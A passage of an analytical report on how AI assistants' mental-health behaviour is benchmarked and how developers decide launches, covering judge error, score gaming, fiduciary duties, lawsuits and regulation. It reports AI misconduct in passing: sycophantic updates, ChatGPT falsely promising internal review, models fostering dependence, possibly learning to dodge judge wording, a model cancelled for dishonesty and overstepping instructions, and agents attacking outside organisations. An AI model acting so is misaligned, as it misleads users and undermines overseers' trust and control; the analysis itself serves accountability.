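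Of the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8% of checks. Grok-3, released 19 months earlier, had the highest, at 67.3%. The rate for the three Claude Opus models hardly changed between February and September 2026, going from 30.8% to 28.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score higher than Grok-4.7 on general benchmarks but violated more checks, so violations don't disappear as models become more capable. The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed.

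ImpactBench is the broadest of these benchmarks. In its first results, ten models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They showed desirable behaviour in 79.1% of tests on mental and emotional health, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of tests on supporting learning. They often failed these learning tests by doing the student's thinking. A model could therefore score very well on VERA-MH and still harm pupils' learning, as the standard chat did for the Turkish students who practised with it.

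In emotional conversations, the models avoided inviting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. A rate this low is a reason to check what counted as an invitation before drawing conclusions about the models, because a strict enough judge would fail nearly every assistant for a friendly closing question.

### How realistic are simulated users?

K-Bench has unusually direct evidence on how realistic its simulated patients are. Vowels and colleagues compared the simulated patients' messages with those of real users in 50 spoken conversations with Amanda, a mental health chatbot. They converted short stretches of text into numerical coordinates that reflect meaning and found that the two sets largely overlapped.

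But the real conversations contained no one at risk, because the original studies had excluded such people. The comparison therefore used simulated users who were not at risk, and it provides no direct evidence about the 160 cases in which someone is in danger. Similar wording is also weaker evidence than similar behaviour, because a simulated user could word each sentence realistically and still disclose suicidal thoughts sooner, or accept advice more readily, than real people do.

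Researchers have tried several ways to get closer to real users:

- Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.
- ImpactBench's organisers asked experts, who rated 81.4% of a sample of conversations as realistic.
- The company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role-plays about suicide, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The six models tested handled explicit risk better than unclear cases.
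- *EUDAIMONIA* took 322 of its opening messages directly from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and had language models adapt the other 647 from it.

One drawback of using real messages is that their writers can't react to the model under test. *EUDAIMONIA* mostly scores a single reply to an opening message. For 229 WildChat conversations in which trouble began only after the first reply, it also scored later replies and found higher violation rates. The models ranked much the same, which suggests that first replies are a fair basis for comparing assistants but make them look better behaved than they are.

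The messages that models adapted for *EUDAIMONIA* seem convincing. Seven people were asked which of two messages a real user had written. When the adapted message had passed a naturalness check, they were right only 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They evidently had an idea of what a real user sounds like, and the adapted messages matched it better than the real ones did. Experts can also mistake a stereotype for a real user, so their ratings of realism call for caution too.

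Users who return over months are harder to simulate. K-Bench covers only single sessions in English, and some of its conversations reached the 20-turn limit before the assistant had begun planning for the person's safety. Vowels and colleagues call for repeated sessions to show whether a model returns to a risk it had set aside. *EUDAIMONIA*'s design code includes rules on notifications and time limits, but the benchmark omits them because they concern the product rather than a reply. Neither K-Bench nor ImpactBench tests the memory of a complete consumer app, so there is little public measurement of how that memory affects behaviour.

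### Errors by the judge

K-Bench's judge, a fixed version of GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians, but the two figures measure different things, because a consensus contains less error than one person's rating and is therefore easier to agree with.

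Suppose that each item has two possible answers and that every clinician matches the consensus 94.4% of the time, with mistakes falling at random. Two clinicians agree when both match it or both miss it:

0.944² + 0.056² = 0.894

This is the agreement K-Bench found between clinicians, so the judge looks about as reliable as one typical clinician. That is still useful, since it can read thousands of transcripts. It did worse on the hardest decision, the severity of suicide risk, where it matched the consensus 77.5% of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed 65.7% of the time. Vowels and colleagues used the 151 transcripts both to calibrate and to validate the judge, so it may be a little less accurate on new ones. GPT-4o also plays the patients in the published results, and a model may read its own kind of writing more easily than a real person's.

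A judge's errors distort low failure rates most. If a judge misses 5% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations, a model that fails 36% of the time appears to fail 37.4% of the time, but one that fails 2% of the time appears to fail 6.8% of the time. As models improve, a judge accurate enough to separate GPT-4o from its successors may not be accurate enough to rank those successors.

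Some of the models in Transluce's evaluation scored about 2% for reinforcing delusions or mania. The judges can't have wrongly flagged much more than 2% of those models' acceptable conversations, or the scores would have been higher. However, the low scores don't show how many failures the judges missed.

Sometimes there is no agreed answer for a judge to match. When outside experts reviewed 18 of ImpactBench's measures, their majority view matched the judge's verdict in 83.3% of cases. But agreement among the experts, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 across the measures. Where agreement is lowest, the judge's verdict mostly reflects the wording of the criterion. The organisers say they used these results to refine the contested definitions.

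### Averages that hide the cases that matter

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cite HealthBench in their reports on new models, and that readers have no clear way to separate the mental health results from the rest of the score.

*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), published in *BMJ Mental Health* and in a series from the research institute RAND, identified 332 mental health conversations among the 5,000 whose scores are averaged. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of the 332, suicidal crisis for 4.5% (about 15 conversations), eating disorders for 1.5% (about five) and psychosis for 0.9% (about three). A model that scored zero on all three psychosis conversations would lose at most 0.06 points out of 100 overall.

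Mental health scores as a whole were fairly close to the overall scores, differing by −0.034 to +0.047 on a scale that runs up to 1, so reporting one separate figure for mental health would change little. The paper recommends reporting results by subgroup and type of failure, along with a comparison to human experts. But with only three conversations about psychosis, even a separate score for it would be mostly noise, and someone would have to write more conversations first. *HealthBench-Psych* counted 610 mental health conversations in the same 5,000, nearly twice as many, so which conversations count as mental health is also a matter of judgement.

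Averages hide problems in newer benchmarks too. Overall scores in K-Bench ranged from 81 to 99, but scores for exploring risk ranged from 22 to 93. Grok-4.7 had the best total on *EUDAIMONIA* but failed 53.1% of the checks on whether it disclosed that it was an AI to someone who seemed to think it was a person.

### Who supplies the data, and who marks the test

Independent evaluators often depend on the companies they evaluate. Transluce couldn't have compared apps with developer interfaces, or checked its simulated users against real traffic, without help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This gives companies some leverage, because they can refuse to help next time. Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with the companies, a detailed disclosure of its working conditions, and the transcripts and verdicts behind its figures. Outsiders can therefore check the scoring,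 but they can't tell what the companies chose not to share.

Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, supports ImpactBench. One member of the K-Bench team has since moved to OpenAI, whose models lead several K-Bench rankings. Neither tie is evidence that anyone altered a result, and such ties are hard to avoid in a small field.

MentalHealthBench is the least independent. OpenAI designed the conversations, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and published the results. Diario TI advises reading the scores as OpenAI's conclusions, not as independent clinical validation. Because the benchmark is open, other researchers can rerun it with a different judge. *EUDAIMONIA* replaced its Claude judge with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the ranking of models hardly changed. A similar result for MentalHealthBench would remove the doubt about OpenAI's choice of judge.

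### When the score becomes the target

Developers can train on any public test, and the test score then becomes a proxy that can be over-optimised, just as a preference score can. Transluce released its personas, rubrics and transcripts, which outsiders need to check its work but which a developer could also use to train for a better score. The K-Bench team publishes its methods and results but keeps the patient instructions, scoring examples and transcripts private, and plans to add harder cases regularly. Withholding this material stops developers from training on it, but also stops outside researchers from checking it for mistakes.

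*EUDAIMONIA* released its opening messages in May 2026 and withheld its 229 longer conversations. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, had the lowest violation rates on both sets. If their developers had merely taught them good answers to the public messages, the improvement should have been smaller on the withheld conversations.

Both sets still apply the same design code, so a model could have learned to avoid the wording that judges look for, such as "I'm always here for you", and found other ways to keep a lonely person talking. ImpactBench's organisers describe their measures as proxies for this reason, and point out that passing a test of support for users' agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. Checking that would mean following real people for weeks or months, as the randomised trials of chatbots did, and comparing their outcomes with the benchmark's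 scores for the version they used.

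## Who decides when metrics and behavioural judgement conflict

A developer can't follow users for months before every launch, so someone has to decide using the evidence available at the time, which may conflict. OpenAI could have held back HH, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but it launched the update on the basis of its good results.

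### Trusting the numbers or the testers

A metric is the same for every launch, and anyone in the company can check the result afterwards. An A/B test also draws on thousands of ordinary users, whereas hands-on testing relies on a few employees who know they are testing and may mistake a matter of taste for a fault. Someone who designed the old personality may dislike the new one simply because they designed the old one, and a team can cite vague unease to delay a rival's project. Even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about replies.

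Testers can notice faults that metrics miss because nobody thought to measure them. OpenAI later said that HH's testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measurements.

One case doesn't show that testers are usually right. HH is well known because the testers' warning was correct. If they had objected to ten other updates that turned out fine, outsiders would probably never have heard about those objections. A company could measure its testers' accuracy by having them write down their objections before the A/B results arrive, then checking months later which were correct.

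Good metrics may also conflict less with testers' warnings than they seem to. Some of OpenAI's staff thought HH was too eager to please, and such a model should do well in an A/B test. Suppose that 90% of flattering updates win their A/B tests and 60% of sound ones do. A win then multiplies the odds that an update is flattering by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. On those figures, the result that persuaded OpenAI to launch was weak evidence that the testers were right. If they had complained that the model was rude, the same result would have been reassuring, because users dislike rudeness. Decision-makers should therefore first work out what the metric would show if the warning were correct.

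### Decision rules

When testers object to an update, a company can treat the objection as advice, treat it as a veto, or pause the launch until someone has designed a test for the suspected fault. Suppose 200 updates win their A/B tests, but 10 of them have a serious fault that no existing test covers. If testers object to 6 of those 10 and to 19 of the 190 sound updates, 24% of their objections are correct.

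| Rule | Faulty updates launched | Sound updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore testers | 10 | 0 |
| Advice, which managers follow one time in three | 8 | about 6 |
| Veto | 4 | 19 |
| Pause for a new test, which catches 5 of the 6 faulty updates and clears 17 of the 19 sound ones | 5 | 2 |

The veto blocks about 3.2 sound updates for each faulty one (19/6), so it is worth having if a faulty launch does more than about 3.2 times as much damage as blocking a sound update. Serious harm to some of several hundred million users would easily pass that threshold, but a slightly irritating tone would not. The pause stops nearly as many faulty updates as the veto and blocks far fewer sound ones, but it delays all 25 updates and depends on someone being able to build a good test quickly.

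Incentives affect how well any of these rules works. Testers will object too often if they get blamed for bad launches but never for delays, and too rarely if their manager is responsible for the launch date.

A minimum standard is a limit that no gain elsewhere can offset. Without one, companies tend to add up the good and bad effects of an update. Suppose a launch score adds one point for each percentage point gained in weekly returns and subtracts half a point for each percentage point increase in flattering replies. An update that raises returns by 3 percentage points and flattery from 2% of replies to 7% scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so it launches. A rule that no more than 5% of replies may be flattering would block it, even if returns had risen by 30 percentage points.

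Minimum standards cover only known faults, so HH might well have met standards written in early 2025. They also allow gradual decline, because three successive updates could each add one point of flattery and stay within the limit. Limiting how much worse each version may be than its predecessor would slow this decline but not stop it, so the company also needs to compare each version with one from a year or two earlier.

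In a staged release, a small share of users get the new version first, and the company expands it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from faults that show quickly, but HH's small A/B test had not exposed its flattery. Dependence that takes months to develop would go undetected unless the stages also lasted months. OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some launches, in which interested users would give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot may like it more than most users do.

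Staged release also depends on the company being able to restore the earlier version. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but when it later retired the model altogether, some users were distressed. The longer a flawed version stays in use, the more people will object to its removal.

### OpenAI's launch-blocking promise

In a May 2025 post, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, and would act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This gives testers more than an advisory role but not quite a veto, because OpenAI didn't say who gives the approval or how strong a signal has to be. It also didn't commit to reporting when it overrules its testers, so outsiders won't normally hear about a warning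 it considered and rejected, though they may hear about a cancelled launch.

OpenAI has kept part of the promise by later testing for sycophancy and emotional reliance. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over honesty and overstepping its instructions is the clearest sign that behaviour can now stop a launch. But those faults had appeared in tests, and OpenAI was already under pressure after its agents had attacked outside organisations. The promise would be harder to keep if testers were uneasy about an update that passed every test and that users liked.

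Several staff accounts, mostly about security rather than the treatment of users, suggest that release dates still carried great weight. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees emailed executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. They worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and nobody added any security measures. The New York Times saw messages in which the two raised their concerns.

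The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI fitted the original GPT-4o's safety tests into one week and sent launch party invitations before testing began. A spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said they had completed all the tests on a compressed timeline and were rethinking the process.

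David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in 2026 and criticised the company in an essay for The Atlantic. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he thinks the sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, and that OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson objects to fixing problems only once they emerge, and wants AI companies to learn from the layers of backup in nuclear engineering and aviation. His job gave him a good view of how launches worked, but his main examples are rogue agents, and making a chatbot's personality warmer or cooler may not require the same precautions as running a nuclear plant.

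Where behavioural staff sit in the company affects how much they can influence a launch. In September 2025 OpenAI moved Model Behavior, the team that had warned about HH, into the larger group that carries out the later stages of training. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, safety staff who work alongside engineers can catch problems before the important choices are made, while a separate team is freer to oppose people whose job is to improve the model and ship it. A company could put behavioural staff in the training group and also keep a few reviewers elsewhere whose careers don't depend on the launch.

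OpenAI has also lost several people who did this kind of work. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reported that Andrea Vallone, who had helped shape ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis, planned to leave. In 2026 the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Tom's Guide says she was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, but notes that people leave companies for many reasons. The departures are therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI makes decisions, but they do leave fewer experienced people there to object.

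Staff and management can also disagree long after a launch. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI closed a teenager's account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. Some employees urged the company to alert the authorities, but it decided not to. In February 2026 the teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI says it found her second account only after the police had identified her. Reporting every violent conversation would expose many harmless people to the police, so the decision was harder than it may seem in hindsight. Still, the employees could only advise, like the testers two months earlier.

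### Developers as fiduciaries

These arrangements all leave the final decision with a company that profits from growth. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that this conflict of interest can wrong users even if the decisions turn out well. A fiduciary is someone who has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit, as a trustee must when managing a trust. The argument runs as follows:

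1. Developers control how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. These choices affect users' mental health, time and ability to make decisions.
2. Users can't inspect the training or the tests, so they can't protect themselves.
3. Over weeks and months, users come to rely on the developer as they share information and adapt the assistant to their needs.
4. Control over someone's interests isn't enough to make a fiduciary, since employers have it too. A fiduciary must also have undertaken to act in the other person's interest.
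5. Developers do this by designing assistants that seem attentive and concerned for the user, even if the terms of service deny any such commitment.
6. Developers therefore owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

Step 5 is the easiest to dispute, because a friendly manner is not usually a promise. A salesman who asks about a customer's children does not become her trustee. Lange's criteria are what the system is for, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long they are meant to use it. A companion app clearly meets them, and a tool for a single session doesn't. Lange also includes a general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details, which would cover many ChatGPT users.

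The duty of loyalty leads Lange to distinguish three kinds of metric.

| Kind of metric | Example | Lange's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that tracks benefit to users | Ratings given once the outcome is known | No conflict, because loyalty requires developers to optimise for it |
| Satisfaction | Thumbs-up rate | An imperfect proxy, so relying on it is first of all a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows about a fault and leaves it because fixing it would cost engagement |
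| Engagement tied to retention or revenue | Daily return rate | A conflict of interest |

On this view, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data in HH was a failure of competence, and knowingly repeating it to keep users would be a breach of loyalty. Return rates are harder to classify. OpenAI treats them as evidence that people find ChatGPT useful, which would put them in the first row, but they also affect its income. A return rate could predict users' benefit better than a thumbs-up does, but Lange objects that a company can't be trusted to judge this impartially when it gains from one of the answers. Similarly, a trustee who invests a trust's money in her own business does wrong even if the investment pays off.

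Lange wants the teams responsible for engagement and retention to be separate from those that decide on training, evaluation and when the assistant should intervene. Developers would also need independent reviews, records of the reasons for decisions and identifiable people accountable for them. In fiduciary practice, someone with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if possible, otherwise neutralise it so that it doesn't affect their judgement, and stop the activity if they can do neither. Lange thinks neutralising is harder for AI developers than for financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, while engagement is closely tied to what the assistant is trained to do.

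That describes Chai's 2023 chatbot better than it describes OpenAI, which reportedly used return rates to help choose between finished versions. A company could prevent this by not showing return rates to the people who make the choice.

Separating the teams has drawbacks. The team that shapes the system's behaviour needs usage data, because a rise in all-night conversations may be the first sign of harm. It would be better to give the teams separate targets and bonuses but let them share data. Someone senior also has to settle disputes between the teams, and that person is responsible for revenue too.

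At OpenAI the conflict extends to the board. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a non-profit foundation controls the for-profit company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, says that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board. Under Lange's account, the overlap itself is the problem, even though directors can serve both bodies honestly.

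#### A duty to find out

Lange's duty of care includes a duty to investigate, so a developer that could detect a harmful pattern but doesn't look has failed its users, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. OpenAI's position in the spring of 2025 is an example. Telegraph India's *What OpenAI did when some ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, another reprint of the investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that Sam Altman and other leaders received many strange emails that March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the team that searched conversations for abuse was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not yet for self-harm or distress.

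In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded over several weeks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in that conversation, so the company may have been able to detect the problem. When Brooks tried to report it, ChatGPT claimed to be passing the conversation on for internal review, which Adler describes as a false promise.

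Lange acknowledges that a duty to investigate would mean closer surveillance of users. A developer may limit its monitoring to protect privacy, but it may not use privacy as an excuse to avoid finding out about harm. Lange therefore wants outside reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer, who can see its data and cost estimates and publish what they find.

OpenAI took a step towards this on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman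 pledged in September. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to reveal whether ChatGPT makes people dependent or how OpenAI weighs testers' objections against return rates.

#### Limits on the experts

Lange's duty of good faith restricts behavioural experts as well as growth teams. Suppose a developer makes its assistant push back more because it believes this would be better for people. Even if the developer announces the change, explains its reasons and expects to lose some engagement, Lange sees a breach, because users never authorised the company to reshape the assistant around its own idea of what is good for them. The developer would need a stronger justification, and should consider a setting that leaves the choice to users. Changes to comply with the law or protect children are acceptable if that is the real reason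 for them.

This is a useful check on the paternalism discussed earlier, but it gives existing users' habits a lot of protection. Developers have much more freedom when they first design an assistant than when they revise it, so a company that released a flattering assistant could owe its users more justification for correcting it than for releasing it. Lange's own duty of candour partly resolves this problem. Flattery misleads people about themselves, so a company that removes it is ending a breach of that duty, not imposing a new view of the good life.

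Critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries argued that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that nobody can enforce such duties at that scale, and that the label could displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the theory to extended use of AI assistants and offering it as a complement to regulation. Duties to individual users also do little for communities. In the earlier example of a community of 1,000, an assistant perfectly loyal to every user would still have given all of them the private answer.

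#### Human-like design as a source of duties

Erickson (2026) reaches similar conclusions with a shorter argument in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*. Erickson argues that if a company designs a chatbot to behave like a trusted adviser, it should meet the standards that apply to doctors, lawyers and investment advisers. Engagement could remain a goal only where it doesn't conflict with the user's interests. The assistant would also have to disclose conflicts of interest. If the man with the meal-delivery business asked about loans, and the company behind the assistant had taken money from payday lenders, the assistant would have to tell him.

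Disclosure works better for a specific payment than for a general tendency. Lange points out that warning users at sign-up that the assistant tends to agree with people would do little good, because they forget the warning or assume that the current reply is an exception. Plans for advertising were part of the reason the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in early 2026, according to Dagens' *Former ChatGPT employee warns of the danger of sharing intimate thoughts*. She regards advertising in a product to which people confide their fears as a basic conflict of interest.

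Erickson considers three objections:

- **A chatbot is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer.** Erickson replies that hammers don't give personal advice, and that the duty could fall on the company instead of the program. The second reply is enough on its own.
- **The standard isn't feasible.** Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices manage it. The comparison helps only so far, because a doctor can examine a patient and answers to a licensing body, whereas an assistant has only what the user types. It is more feasible to regulate how a company makes its decisions than to judge each of its assistant's replies.
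- **A loyal assistant might refuse too much, such as a request for advice on vapes.** Erickson would have it warn people and still inform them, and refuse only egregious requests. The paper leaves open where to draw the line, which is the question on which testers and users are most likely to disagree.

### Lawsuits and attorneys general

Plaintiffs and public officials are also pressing companies to change how they make these decisions. The best-known private suit concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His family alleges that his use of ChatGPT led to his death and that OpenAI intentionally designed the chatbot to foster psychological dependence. The case was still pending in January 2026, according to El Financiero's *El lado oscuro de los chatbots de IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation.

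Many more followed. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records seven suits in California in November 2025. They allege that GPT-4o caused or contributed to four suicides, severe mental health crises and financial ruin. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the total had passed 50 by 4 September 2026. Thirty of these were new suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so the total reflects that one event more than how often chatbots cause harm.

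All of these are allegations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, but notes that such links don't establish that the chatbot caused any of them. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours about suicide may already have been in danger. To win damages, a family generally has to show that the product contributed to the harm, whereas Lange would find a breach of loyalty in a decision made under a conflict of interest, even if it harmed nobody.

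Lawsuits can nevertheless reveal how a company made its decisions, because courts can order it to hand over test results and internal messages. Those records may eventually provide better evidence about OpenAI's promise to block launches than the company's own reports do. The possibility of disclosure may also make employees more reluctant to put a warning in writing.

OpenAI has publicly responded that serious cases are unusual and that its models have improved. El Financiero reports Altman's estimate that fewer than 1% of weekly users have an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that could still be several million people. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

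Not all outside testers share the company's confidence. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the group, Common Sense Media, gave the product that rating and said it had failed in five key areas. The assessment is independent, but it isn't a legal finding.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked the companies to separate safety decisions from the pursuit of revenue and to make named executives responsible for the results. They also wanted outside researchers to be free to test models and publish their findings without the companies' approval. These requests closely resemble Lange's proposals, but they come from officials who can sue. The letter was not binding and did not establish any wrongdoing.

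### Rules about behaviour and rules about goals

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier version of the bill to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use a chatbot more. A company can therefore comply with the law and still choose between versions of its chatbot by the rate at which users return.

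China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. It also called for reminding users, adults as well as children, to pause after two hours of continuous use.

A ban on a goal comes closer to the source of the conflict, but it is harder to enforce. An inspector can check whether a reminder appears after two or three hours, but showing that a company aimed at dependence would require evidence of intent, which may not exist. A team that picks whichever version brings the most people back each month can end up with a product that fosters dependence, even if nobody wrote that down as a goal. A regulator could address this by requiring companies to record which metrics they used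 to decide each launch, what their testers objected to and who overruled them.
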